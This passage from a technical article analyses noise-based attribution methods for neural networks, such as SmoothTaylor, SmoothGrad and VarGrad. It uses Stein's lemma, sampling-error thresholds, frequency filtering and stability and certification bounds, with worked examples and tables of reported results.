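| Sum of the scores | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| $f(x) - f(z)$ | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

For each draw, the sum of the scores misses the output difference by about a tenth. The two differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel when averaged, but both errors are +0.05, so the average error is also +0.05. The averaged scores therefore add up to twice the average difference. The same is true for any quadratic if opposite draws balance and the average difference is not zero. Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines gives average scores of 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to exactly 0.05.

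If larger noise lowers the network's output substantially, complete scores should have a larger sum. For example, if the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 for the clean image and an average of 0.3 for the noisy ones, complete scores should add up to the difference, 0.6. But the first-order approximation is least reliable when the noise changes the output that much. Goh and colleagues do not report the outputs at their noisy images or the sums of their scores, so their experiment does not show how closely SmoothTaylor satisfies completeness at the noise levels they recommend.

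## What the scores measure on average

As the number of draws grows, the network's slope at the input drops out of SmoothTaylor's averaged scores, leaving only curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. This follows from a standard lemma in statistics and holds for both smooth and ReLU networks.

### Stein's lemma and the mean score

A single draw puts the baseline at $b = x + \varepsilon$. The distance from baseline to input is then $-\varepsilon_i$ in variable $i$, and the first-order score is

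$$a_i = -\varepsilon_i\, f_i(x+\varepsilon).$$

This multiplies a normally distributed number by a function of the same number. Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, gives the mean of such a product. If $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the slope of $g$ has a finite average size, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, g(\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[g'(\varepsilon)].$$

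The proof is one integration by parts. The normal density $p$ satisfies $\varepsilon\, p(\varepsilon) = -\sigma^2 p'(\varepsilon)$, so

$$\int \varepsilon\, g\, p \; d\varepsilon = -\sigma^2\int g\, p' \; d\varepsilon = \sigma^2\int g'\, p \; d\varepsilon.$$

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero quickly. Intuitively, positive and negative noise cancel if $g$ is constant, but if $g$ rises, its larger values coincide with positive noise and the mean is positive.

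To apply the lemma to the score, hold the noise in the other variables fixed and let $g$ be the partial derivative $f_i$. Its slope in variable $i$ is the second derivative $f_{ii}$, so the mean score is $-\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f_{ii}(x+\varepsilon)]$. Now let $F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the Gaussian-smoothed network, whose output is the average of the original output over noisy copies of the input. For a smooth network, the average of the second derivatives is the second derivative of the average, which gives

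$$\mathbb{E}[a_i] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The quadratic $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ has slopes of 7 and 6 at the input $(2,1)$, but its second derivatives are 2 and 0, so the mean scores are $-2\sigma^2$ and 0. The second mean is 0, however steeply the output rises with $x_2$, because the output is linear in $x_2$. The interaction contributes nothing to either mean because the noise in the two variables is independent. The pair of opposite draws in the previous section gave averages of 0.04 and 0.06 only because the two variables' noise values had opposite signs in each draw.

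*The mean score can also be written without any derivatives.* *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) uses Stein's lemma twice to get second derivatives from a function's outputs. The same step turns the mean score into

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i] = -\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)\right].$$

The bracket is positive when variable $i$ has moved by more than $\sigma$ and negative when it has moved by less, so the mean score compares outputs after large moves with outputs after small ones. The square removes the direction of the move, so a variable that raises the output can have the same mean score as one that lowers it.

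### Two functions at σ = 0.5

For the linear function $f = 2x$, each draw's score is $-2\varepsilon$, which exactly equals the output difference $f(x) - f(b)$ for that draw's baseline. The scores have mean 0 because the baselines are distributed symmetrically around the input. Their standard deviation is 1, so an average over 100 draws has an expected value of 0 and a standard error of 0.1.

For $f = x^2$, the slope at the baseline is $2(x+\varepsilon)$ and the score is $-2x\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$. The first term averages to zero and the second to $-2\sigma^2 = -0.5$. The mean score is therefore the same at $x = 0$, where the function is flat, and at $x = 10$, where its slope is 20.

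The output difference for $x^2$ is $-2x\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$, with a mean of −0.25, so on average the first-order scores overshoot that mean by a factor of two. Integrated Gradients from the same baselines equals the output difference on every draw, so its mean is also −0.25. The average slope between $b$ and $x$ is $b + x$, and multiplying it by $x - b$ gives $x^2 - b^2$, the output difference.

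Integrated Gradients therefore keeps completeness, but it loses the slope as well. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the input to the baseline, the noise is $t\varepsilon$, and Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i] = -\sigma^2\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial^2 F_{t\sigma}(x)}{\partial x_i^2}\,dt.$$

This averages the curvature over all noise levels from zero to $\sigma$, with more weight on the larger ones. Expected Gradients with noise centred on the input has the same mean.

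### ReLU networks and SmoothHess

One step of the derivation fails for ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so averaging $f_{ii}$ over draws would give a predicted mean score of zero.

The final formula is still correct. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any function with a bounded slope, the mean of $\varepsilon_i f_j(x+\varepsilon)$, divided by $\sigma^2$, is the second derivative of $F_\sigma$ in variables $i$ and $j$. Setting $j = i$ and multiplying by $-\sigma^2$ gives the mean score. This last step is a separate derivation, because *SmoothHess* studies interactions between variables rather than baseline scores.

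A single ReLU unit shows where the curvature comes from. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, half the draws land where the slope is 0 and score 0. The other half land where the slope is 1 and get a negative score of $-\varepsilon$. The mean is −0.20, although the second derivative is zero at every point drawn. At $x = 1$, nearly all draws land where the slope is 1, so their scores mostly cancel and the mean is only −0.03. $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ also has a mean score of −0.20 at zero, even though raising $x$ can only lower its output.

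The smoothed curvature contains information about the network. In one test, Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the function $Kx_1x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, the estimated interaction was close to 2.5, the average of the four values, at every noise variance they tried above about 0.003. When they replaced the ReLUs with softplus units, the estimate was almost never 2.5, whatever the sharpness of the softplus.

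Adding the smoothed second derivatives to SmoothGrad's slopes also improved predictions of image classifiers' outputs at random points around an input, lowering the squared error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance. For the predicted class on handwritten digits, within a radius of 0.25, the error fell from $4.5\times10^{-6}$ to $9.6\times10^{-7}$. But these predictions use both the slopes and the curvature, while an averaged first-order score contains only each variable's curvature with itself.

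People who train networks already use the same product to estimate curvature, but they add the noise to the weights instead of the input. *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) derives the identity for that purpose. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) compares the product-based estimate with two estimators that use squared gradients, and the product-based estimate gives the best results on a small image classifier.

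### Why finite averages can resemble a gradient map

Sampling error probably explains much of why SmoothTaylor's maps highlight sensible parts of a photograph, even if averaging removes the slope.

As in a single linear region, the slope multiplies the average noise, which is not exactly zero after $R$ draws. If the slope at the input is $g_i$, this part of the score has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma\,|g_i|}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

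The true mean score is zero for both $f = 2x$ and $f = 20x$, but after 100 draws at $\sigma = 0.5$, the estimate is typically off by 0.1 for the first and by 1 for the second. A map of absolute values would usually show the second variable as much brighter, as a gradient map would. SmoothGrad's sampling error also depends on the gradient. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a bound on this error that grows with the largest gradient norm and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{R}$.

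Let $h_i$ be the second derivative of $F_\sigma$ in variable $i$, so that the mean score has size $\sigma^2|h_i|$. It exceeds the sampling error from the slope once

$$R > \left(\frac{g_i}{\sigma h_i}\right)^2.$$

For $x^2$ at $x = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the threshold is 400 draws. With 100 draws, the sampling error is 1.0 and the mean is −0.5, so the score is positive about 30 per cent of the time.

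In an image, the slope for one pixel also changes with the noise in all the others. A better threshold replaces $g_i$ with the root mean square of the slope over the noisy images, which can be estimated from the gradients already computed for the scores. For example, suppose the earlier unit, which adds up 784 pixels with weights of 0.1, passes its sum through a sigmoid, and the sum is 2 at the input. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the root-mean-square slope for each pixel is about 0.0109 and the smoothed second derivative is about −0.00079, so the threshold is about 19,000 draws. With 200 draws, the most that Goh and colleagues used, the sampling error would be nearly ten times the mean.

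Trained networks can curve much more than one sigmoid. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measured a standard classifier of small colour photographs, each with 3,072 pixel values. The gradient of its loss had an average length of 19.66, and the largest curvature in any direction averaged about 6,062.

If both are spread evenly over the pixels, each pixel has a slope of about 0.35 and a second derivative of about 2. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the simple threshold is then three draws. But if all the curvature lies in one direction, every pixel's slope also shifts with the noise in the other 3,071 pixels, and the better threshold rises to about 3,000 draws. These figures are rough, because the measurements are of the loss instead of a class score, and the curvature at a point may not persist over the distance the noise covers.

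Below the threshold, a map of absolute scores is roughly a map of slope sizes with each pixel multiplied by a random factor. Goh and colleagues' perturbation measure averages absolute scores over windows, so their good results are compatible with scores that are mostly sampling error.

Even with unlimited draws, a curvature map can look like a gradient map. If a network is one smooth unit with weights $w_i$, the slope for pixel $i$ is proportional to $w_i$ and the mean score is proportional to $w_i^2$. Both maps then rank the pixels in the same order by magnitude, but the mean scores all have the same sign.

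### Ways to keep the slope

Centring the noise on a point $\mu$ other than the input restores the slope. With $b = \mu + \varepsilon$, the distance becomes $x_i - \mu_i - \varepsilon_i$, and the mean first-order score is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i] = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\frac{\partial F_\sigma(\mu)}{\partial x_i} - \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F_\sigma(\mu)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

For a linear model with weights $w_i$, this is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is what most people expect an attribution score to measure. For a nonlinear network, the score uses the slope at $\mu$, which may differ greatly from the slope at the input. A variable whose value equals $\mu_i$ gets only the curvature term.

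One can also take the absolute value of each draw's score before averaging. For a linear model, the mean is then about $0.8\,\sigma|w_i|$ and doesn't shrink with more draws. However, the scores lose their signs and no longer add up to an output difference. Goh and colleagues average first and then take the absolute value, so the slope can cancel.

SmoothGrad scores are slopes because the method doesn't multiply the gradient by $x_i - b_i$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that the mean SmoothGrad score is exactly the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed network, which generally differs from the gradient of the original network. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) makes this distinction for gradient estimates based on Stein's lemma, which are unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original.

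The table gives the means at $x = 3$ with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Average over draws | $f = 2x$ | $f = x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score, noise centred on the input | 0 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise centred on the input | 0 | −0.25 |
| First-order score, noise centred on 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise centred on 1 | 4 | 7.75 |
| Absolute first-order score, noise centred on the input | 0.80 | 2.39 |
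| SmoothGrad | 2 | 6 |

With the noise centred on 1, the first-order score for $x^2$ is less than half the mean output difference of 7.75, because the function is much flatter at 1 than at 3. Moving the centre away from the input makes the average score depend on the slope again, but it also adds the error of a first-order expansion over a longer distance.

Some versions of SmoothGrad also discard signs before averaging. *BayesGrad* (2018), a method for networks that predict the properties of molecules and other graphs, defines SmoothGrad as an average of gradient norms. Averaging absolute values no longer gives the gradient of the smoothed network, because positive and negative slopes don't cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging, and *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that its scores for a pixel can contradict each other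 when the user changes the settings.

### The Taylor series for SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths anything. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy in a Taylor series around the input and average the terms. Odd powers of the noise cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i(x+\varepsilon)] \approx f_i(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f_i(x)}{\partial x_j^2} + \dots,$$

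with further terms of even order. They read this as the original gradient plus higher-order derivatives, and head the theorem "SmoothGrad Does Not Make Gradient Smooth".

The series is correct, but it is the series for a Gaussian blur, so the conclusion does not follow. If the gradient oscillates as $\sin(kx)$ with $k\sigma = 3$, the first three terms multiply the oscillation by $1 - 4.5 + 10.125$, or about 6.6, which looks like amplification. The full series multiplies it by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, nearly removing it.

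Later work supports the smoothing interpretation without a Taylor series. Wang and colleagues identify SmoothGrad with the gradient of the smoothed network and bound how fast that gradient can change. If the network's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. This bound is 8 for a probability with $\sigma = 0.5$, whereas the gradient of an unsmoothed ReLU network can jump at a point. *AdaptGrad* also derives SmoothGrad as a sampled estimate of the gradient convolved with a Gaussian density. With a finite number $R$ of draws, the average for a ReLU network still jumps, but each draw contributes only $1/R$ of it.

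SmoothGrad smooths fluctuations in the gradient across possible inputs, as Smilkov and colleagues intended. The mathematics doesn't require neighbouring pixels in one map to have similar scores, so Seo and colleagues would be right if they were describing smoothness within a map.

The second theorem concerns VarGrad, which replaces SmoothGrad's mean with the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies. Seo and colleagues write this variance as a sum of squared higher derivatives and conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) repeats this conclusion. It is true in the sense that adding a linear function to the network shifts every gradient by the same constant, which leaves the variance unchanged. The mean first-order score is also unchanged, because a linear function has no curvature.

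The formula holds only for small noise, because it leaves out products of different derivatives. If the gradient is $\sin x$ and the input is 0, the variance at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.197, but the squared terms up to third order sum to 0.257. The missing product of the first and third derivatives accounts for most of the difference.

Readers can also easily misread "independent" as "unrelated". For one smooth unit and small noise, VarGrad is proportional to $w_i^2$, so it ranks the pixels exactly as gradient magnitude does. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes VarGrad more safely, as a map of where the gradient is sensitive to noise.

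## Stability across draws, noise levels and nearby inputs

An attribution map computed from a Gaussian-perturbed baseline can change if the program draws different noise, the user picks a different $\sigma$, or the input changes slightly. A setting that makes the map less sensitive to one of these can make it more sensitive to another.

### Different random draws

In a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, a single draw gives variable $i$ the score

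$$a_i = -w_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Each score is negative as often as positive, whatever the sign of $w_i$. A second draw uses independent noise, so the two maps are uncorrelated. For a 784-pixel digit with weights of equal size, the measured correlation is usually within a few hundredths of zero. If the weights differ in size, the maps of $|a_i|$ are positively correlated, with a correlation of about 0.39 for normally distributed weights. Here, SmoothGrad returns $w_i$ on every draw, so its map doesn't change.

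For a linear model, averaging over $R$ draws reduces the sampling error to $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{R}$, but the true mean score is zero, so the averaged score shrinks at the same rate. Two maps averaged over 10,000 draws each are as uncorrelated as two maps from single draws. Stretching every map to the full range of brightness hides the shrinkage.

In a curved network the maps do converge eventually, since the mean score measures curvature. Let $R_0$ be the number of draws at which the mean score is as large as its sampling error. If $R_0$ is similar for all pixels, the cosine similarity of two independent maps, which is 1 for proportional maps and about 0 for unrelated ones, is roughly

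$$\frac{R}{R + R_0}.$$

For the sigmoid unit that adds up 784 pixels, $R_0$ was about 19,000, so two maps of 200 draws each have a similarity of 0.01. Reaching 0.9 would take about 170,000 draws per map.

SmoothGrad converges much faster relative to its own size. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a bound on the draws it needs. If the gradient's length never exceeds $L$, the number of draws that brings the whole map within a distance $e$ of its mean, with probability $1-q$, is proportional to

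$$\left(\frac{L}{e}\right)^2 \ln\frac{n}{q}.$$

Their proof controls each variable separately, which on its own would require about $n$ times as many draws. Treating the gradient as a single vector instead gives a bound of the stated size. The root-mean-square error of the whole map is at most $L/\sqrt{R}$, or a tenth of $L$ after 100 draws.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad has the same mean as C-LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs at the noisy copies. C-LIME needs no gradients, so it offers an independent check on a SmoothGrad map. In their experiments, the two agreed closely after about 100 draws. But the networks had ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 input variables, so we can't apply that figure to image classifiers.

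### Paired draws

A program can use each noise vector twice, once as $\varepsilon$ and once as $-\varepsilon$. The average first-order score of the pair is

$$-\frac{\varepsilon_i}{2}\Big(f_i(x+\varepsilon) - f_i(x-\varepsilon)\Big) \approx -f_{ii}\,\varepsilon_i^2 - \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j.$$

The slope at the input appears in both gradients and cancels exactly. For a linear model, every pair gives zero, which is the correct mean.

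For $f = x^2$ at $x = 10$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the mean score is −0.5. A hundred independent draws have a sampling error of 1.0. Fifty pairs use the same number of gradients and have an error of 0.1, which would take about 10,000 independent draws to match.

The saving is smaller for an image because pairing does not remove the interactions between pixels. In the sigmoid unit, the second term of the formula sums the noise from the other 783 pixels. The sampling error falls to the size of the mean score after about 785 pairs, or 1,570 gradients, compared with 19,000 gradients without pairing.

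Pairing the draws also removes the leftover gradient that can make an averaged map resemble a gradient map, so a convincing map may become faint or unfamiliar. In a ReLU network, the paired map is blank if both draws in a pair fall in the input's linear region. Pairing is therefore a low-compute way to test whether a SmoothTaylor map shows curvature or a leftover gradient.

### The noise level as a filter

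Taking more draws cannot remove the dependence on $\sigma$, because the mean itself changes with $\sigma$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* explains this dependence in terms of frequencies. If one pixel's value changes while the others stay fixed, the output traces a curve that can be written as a sum of waves. A high frequency here means that the output fluctuates rapidly as the pixel brightens, not that the picture has fine detail.

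Differentiating the wave $\sin(kx)$ multiplies its height by $k$, so the gradient exaggerates rapid waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which suppresses them. Together the two steps give each wave a weight of

$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2},$$

which is greatest at $k = 1/\sigma$. SmoothGrad therefore works as a band-pass filter, and $\sigma$ sets the band. The function $f = \sin 2x_1 + \sin 10x_2$ at the origin gives these mean SmoothGrad scores:

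| σ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 6.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.00004 |

The ranking reverses at a $\sigma$ of about 0.18. Both rankings are correct for the smoothed function at their own noise level.

The averaged first-order scores pass through a similar filter with weight $\sigma^2k^2e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which peaks at $k = \sqrt2/\sigma$ and cuts slow waves more sharply. They also respond to a different part of the curve. The spectral paper points out that a gradient averaged over noise symmetric around the input depends only on the odd part of the function, which changes sign when the move is reversed. Curvature depends only on the even part. In the example, both mean first-order scores are zero at the origin for every $\sigma$ because sine is odd.

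The paper's argument that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself rests on a weight that in the notation above is $k^2e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}$, which lets two pixels swap ranks as $\sigma$ changes. The derivation replaces the mean squared gradient with the total square of a blurred gradient, which is a different quantity. For $\sin(kx)$ the mean squared gradient is

$$\frac{k^2}{2}\Big(1 + \cos(2kx)\,e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

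and it settles at $k^2/2$ as $\sigma$ grows, since squares can't cancel.

The conclusion still holds, but through a different mechanism. For $f = \sin x_1 + \sin 2x_2$ at $(0, 0.66)$, the squared slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and about 0.25. At $\sigma = 1$, the mean squared slopes are 0.57 and 2.0. Here the faster wave, $\sin 2x_2$, gains importance as the noise increases, which is the opposite of what the paper's formula predicts.

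The paper proposes two remedies. The first picks the $\sigma$ whose filter best matches the classifier's frequencies, which amounts to maximising $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the total squared gradient. For a sine wave that product grows without limit, so whether a best value exists depends on how the program mixes in the noise; the experiments blend the image with noise instead of adding noise to it. The second, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over noise levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

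The researchers tested both by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording the classifier's output. A lower result means that the output fell faster. On ImageNet the results, with uncertainties of 0.007 to 0.009, were:

| Method | Plain gradients | Squared gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, σ at 10% of the pixel range | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| SmoothGrad, σ optimised for each image | – | 0.187 |
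| SpectralLens | – | 0.169 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the distance | 0.182 | 0.168 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the distance | 0.204 | 0.187 |

Squaring helped, but neither remedy beat the simple 10 per cent rule on this measure. The paper reports that optimising $\sigma$ adapts better to Food101, a collection of food photographs. A fixed rule usefully lets two users obtain the same map, but that map still reflects one band of frequencies. SpectralLens comes closer to addressing this problem because it combines bands, although its uniform distribution over $\sigma$ is itself a choice made for simplicity.

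Multiplying by the distance to the baseline made Integrated Gradients worse in both columns. That test used a fixed baseline, so it only suggests what might happen with a noisy one. A deletion test, such as SmoothTaylor's, can identify a good range of noise levels without showing that the maps within that range agree with each other. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the baseline and the perturbation distribution with every attribution. For a Gaussian baseline, the report has to include $\sigma$, the pixel scale and the number of draws.

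### Small changes to the input

Let $G(x)$ be the mean SmoothGrad map and $p$ the density of the noise. Moving the input by a vector $\delta$ shifts the bell curve over which the gradient is averaged:

$$G(x+\delta) - G(x) = \int \nabla f(y)\,\big(p(y-x-\delta) - p(y-x)\big)\,dy.$$

If the gradient's length is at most $L$, the change is at most $L$ times the area between the two bell curves. That area depends only on the distance moved, $\lVert\delta\rVert$. It equals $4\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert/2\sigma) - 2$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since $\Phi$ is steepest at zero,

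$$\lVert G(x+\delta) - G(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma} \approx 0.80\,\frac{L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

The bound does not require second derivatives, so it applies to ReLU networks. At $\sigma = 0.5$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the map by at most $0.16L$.

Agarwal and colleagues state the same kind of bound with the constant $1/2$ in place of 0.80, which is too small because the smoothed gradient of $f = L|x|$ changes at a rate of $0.80L/\sigma$ at zero. The error is in a lemma that equates the area between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that area. Restoring the missing factor of 2 changes their bound to $L/\sigma$, and their qualitative conclusion still holds.

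The constant does not depend on the number of variables, as they stress, but the distance between inputs does. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 0.01 moves the image by 3.9. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the bound is then $6.2L$, which is uninformative because two gradients of length $L$ can never differ by more than $2L$. For images, the guarantee is useful only when the total length of the change is small, which excludes many changes that are too slight to see.

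To test robustness, Agarwal and colleagues took ten neighbours of each input, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every variable, and recorded the largest difference between the maps. With $\sigma = 1$, this difference fell towards zero as the number of draws rose, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off after about 200 draws. On company bankruptcy data, smaller noise levels reached stability with fewer draws, although the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for small $\sigma$.

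The two findings are compatible because the theorem limits the worst change in the mean map, while the experiment also includes sampling error. Even at the same input, two independent maps of $R$ draws can differ by up to about $L\sqrt{2/R}$, which is $0.1L$ for 200 draws. With less noise, the sampled gradients vary less, which reduces the sampling error. In a small, smooth network, this reduction probably matters more than the change in the mean map.

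A fixed random seed can make a test on nearby inputs misleading. If both inputs use the same draws, a linear model gives two identical maps of $-w_i\varepsilon_i$, which look perfectly stable even though another seed would give an entirely different map. A fair test needs one comparison with shared draws and another with fresh ones.

### Sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability directly. For a map $A(x)$, their max-sensitivity is

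$$\max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert A(y) - A(x)\rVert.$$

In the experiments, the measure was the largest difference over 50 random neighbours, with each map rescaled to length 1 and every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. A random search can miss the worst neighbour, so a small value does not show that a map would withstand a deliberate attack.

A constant map has perfect sensitivity, so they pair the measure with infidelity, the squared error in predicting output changes, which Deng and colleagues also used. One of their perturbations replaces the input with a noisy baseline $b = x_0 + \varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is a clean baseline such as the average image. Their tests use $x_0 = 0$, so the noise is centered on a black image rather than on the input.

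They also derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity. With $p = x - b$, it is the least-squares solution

$$A^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[pp^{\mathsf T}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\,(f(x) - f(x-p))\big].$$

Centring the noise on the input makes $p = -\varepsilon$, and Stein's lemma turns the formula into the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed network. The mean SmoothGrad map is therefore the best linear explanation for predicting the output difference for a random Gaussian-perturbed baseline. It must be multiplied by $x - b$ separately for each baseline, because multiplying before averaging discards that information. On a linear model, SmoothGrad has zero infidelity, while the averaged first-order scores are zero and predict that the output never changes.

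Yeh and colleagues then smoothed existing maps by averaging them over 200 nearby inputs. They used uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, not Gaussian noise. Each cell gives the value before and after smoothing, and "multiplied" means multiplied by the distance to a zero baseline.

| Map | Images | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied | Digits | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
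| Gradient, multiplied | Digits | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied | Digits | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| Gradient, multiplied | CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied | CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Gradient, multiplied | ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied | ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

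Smoothing usually made the maps much steadier, but it helped less on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only the first two rows show large improvements in infidelity. Those rows use the noisy baseline, while the others remove square patches, so the table can't show whether the multiplication or the test itself accounts for the smaller improvements.

Two theorems support the experiment. The first bounds a smoothed map's sensitivity by the average sensitivity of the original maps around the input. The second bounds infidelity after smoothing by $C_2/(1 - 2\sqrt{C_1})$ times the average infidelity. $C_1$ is small if changes in the network's output vary less between nearby inputs than the map's errors do, and $C_2$ is small if those errors cancel. The paper requires $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only for $C_1 < 1/4$.

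### Scores multiplied by a random distance

The sensitivity theorem applies to any map that is computed separately at each nearby input and then averaged, including Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline. It does not apply to SmoothTaylor, where the factor $x_i - b_i$ makes the term for every draw depend on the original input. Agarwal and colleagues' convergence and robustness results do not cover SmoothTaylor either, since they concern only SmoothGrad and C-LIME.

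The smoothing argument does carry over in a changed form. Suppose the partial derivative for variable $i$ never exceeds $L_i$ in size. Applying the same shift of the bell curve to $-\varepsilon_i f_i(x+\varepsilon)$ shows that the mean first-order score changes by at most

$$0.97\,L_i\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The constant is the mean of $|1 - z^2|$ for a standard normal $z$. The bound no longer depends on the noise level, so a larger $\sigma$ doesn't lower it. The scores can grow in proportion to $\sigma$, up to about $0.8\sigma L_i$, and the change is at most $1.2\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ as a fraction of that maximum. But the mean score is often far below the maximum, as in a nearly linear network, and then the bound is of little use for predicting how similar two rescaled maps will look.

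The guarantee is even weaker for Integrated Gradients from the noisy baseline. The path ends at the input, where no noise remains to smooth the gradient, so the bound gains a factor that grows with the logarithm of $\sigma/\lVert\delta\rVert$.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

More recent work uses Gaussian noise to certify parts of a map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, label each pixel by whether it belongs to the top $K$ per cent of scores. They recompute the map on noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel if its label stays the same in more than a fraction $\tau$ of them. The majority label is then guaranteed for every image within a distance of

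$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$ and 100 copies, the guarantee holds up to a distance of 0.10 with 99.9 per cent confidence. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each value by only 0.00026. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original map.

The researchers tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When they scored the input pixels directly, they could certify almost no pixels for Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients. They blame these methods' dependence on input values, but the plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input, did about as badly, so unstable gradients are the likelier cause. RISE, which averages the output over random masks, and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance of stability and accuracy.

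A map can also have a high certification rate without being informative. When a late layer of the network was scored instead, gradient maps were among the most stable, but they located the right object in a grid of four images no better than chance. On one network, those maps formed almost the same grid pattern every time. The certification rate also depends on $K$. If $K$ is 10, a map of pure noise leaves each pixel outside the top tenth 90 per cent of the time, so with enough copies the pixels would pass the 75 per cent threshold and be certified as unimportant. Pixels certified as important are therefore better evidence than the total number of certified pixels.

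### Stability and the smoothed network

A smoothed map can be steady because it describes a smoother function than the network. For example, $f = x + 0.1\sin 50x$ has a gradient of 6 at $x = 0$, but its mean SmoothGrad score at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 1.00. If $x$ rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.058, where the gradient predicts 0.06 and SmoothGrad predicts 0.01. If $x$ rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.49, where the gradient predicts 3 and SmoothGrad predicts 0.5. The smoothed score predicts the effect of large changes better, but it doesn't show the rapid fluctuation that an attacker could exploit with a tiny change.

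The digit experiment of Yeh and colleagues shows the same tension between fidelity and stability. The map optimised for the noisy baseline had the lowest infidelity, 0.51, but its max-sensitivity of 0.35 was higher than the 0.22 and 0.23 of the smoothed maps. Some of the variation that smoothing removes reflects real changes in the network's behaviour.

Smoothing a classifier to guarantee stable attributions lowers its accuracy. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that earlier certificates depend on heavy smoothing and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance of accuracy and stability. If the smoothed classifier is used for prediction, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the same model that makes the predictions.

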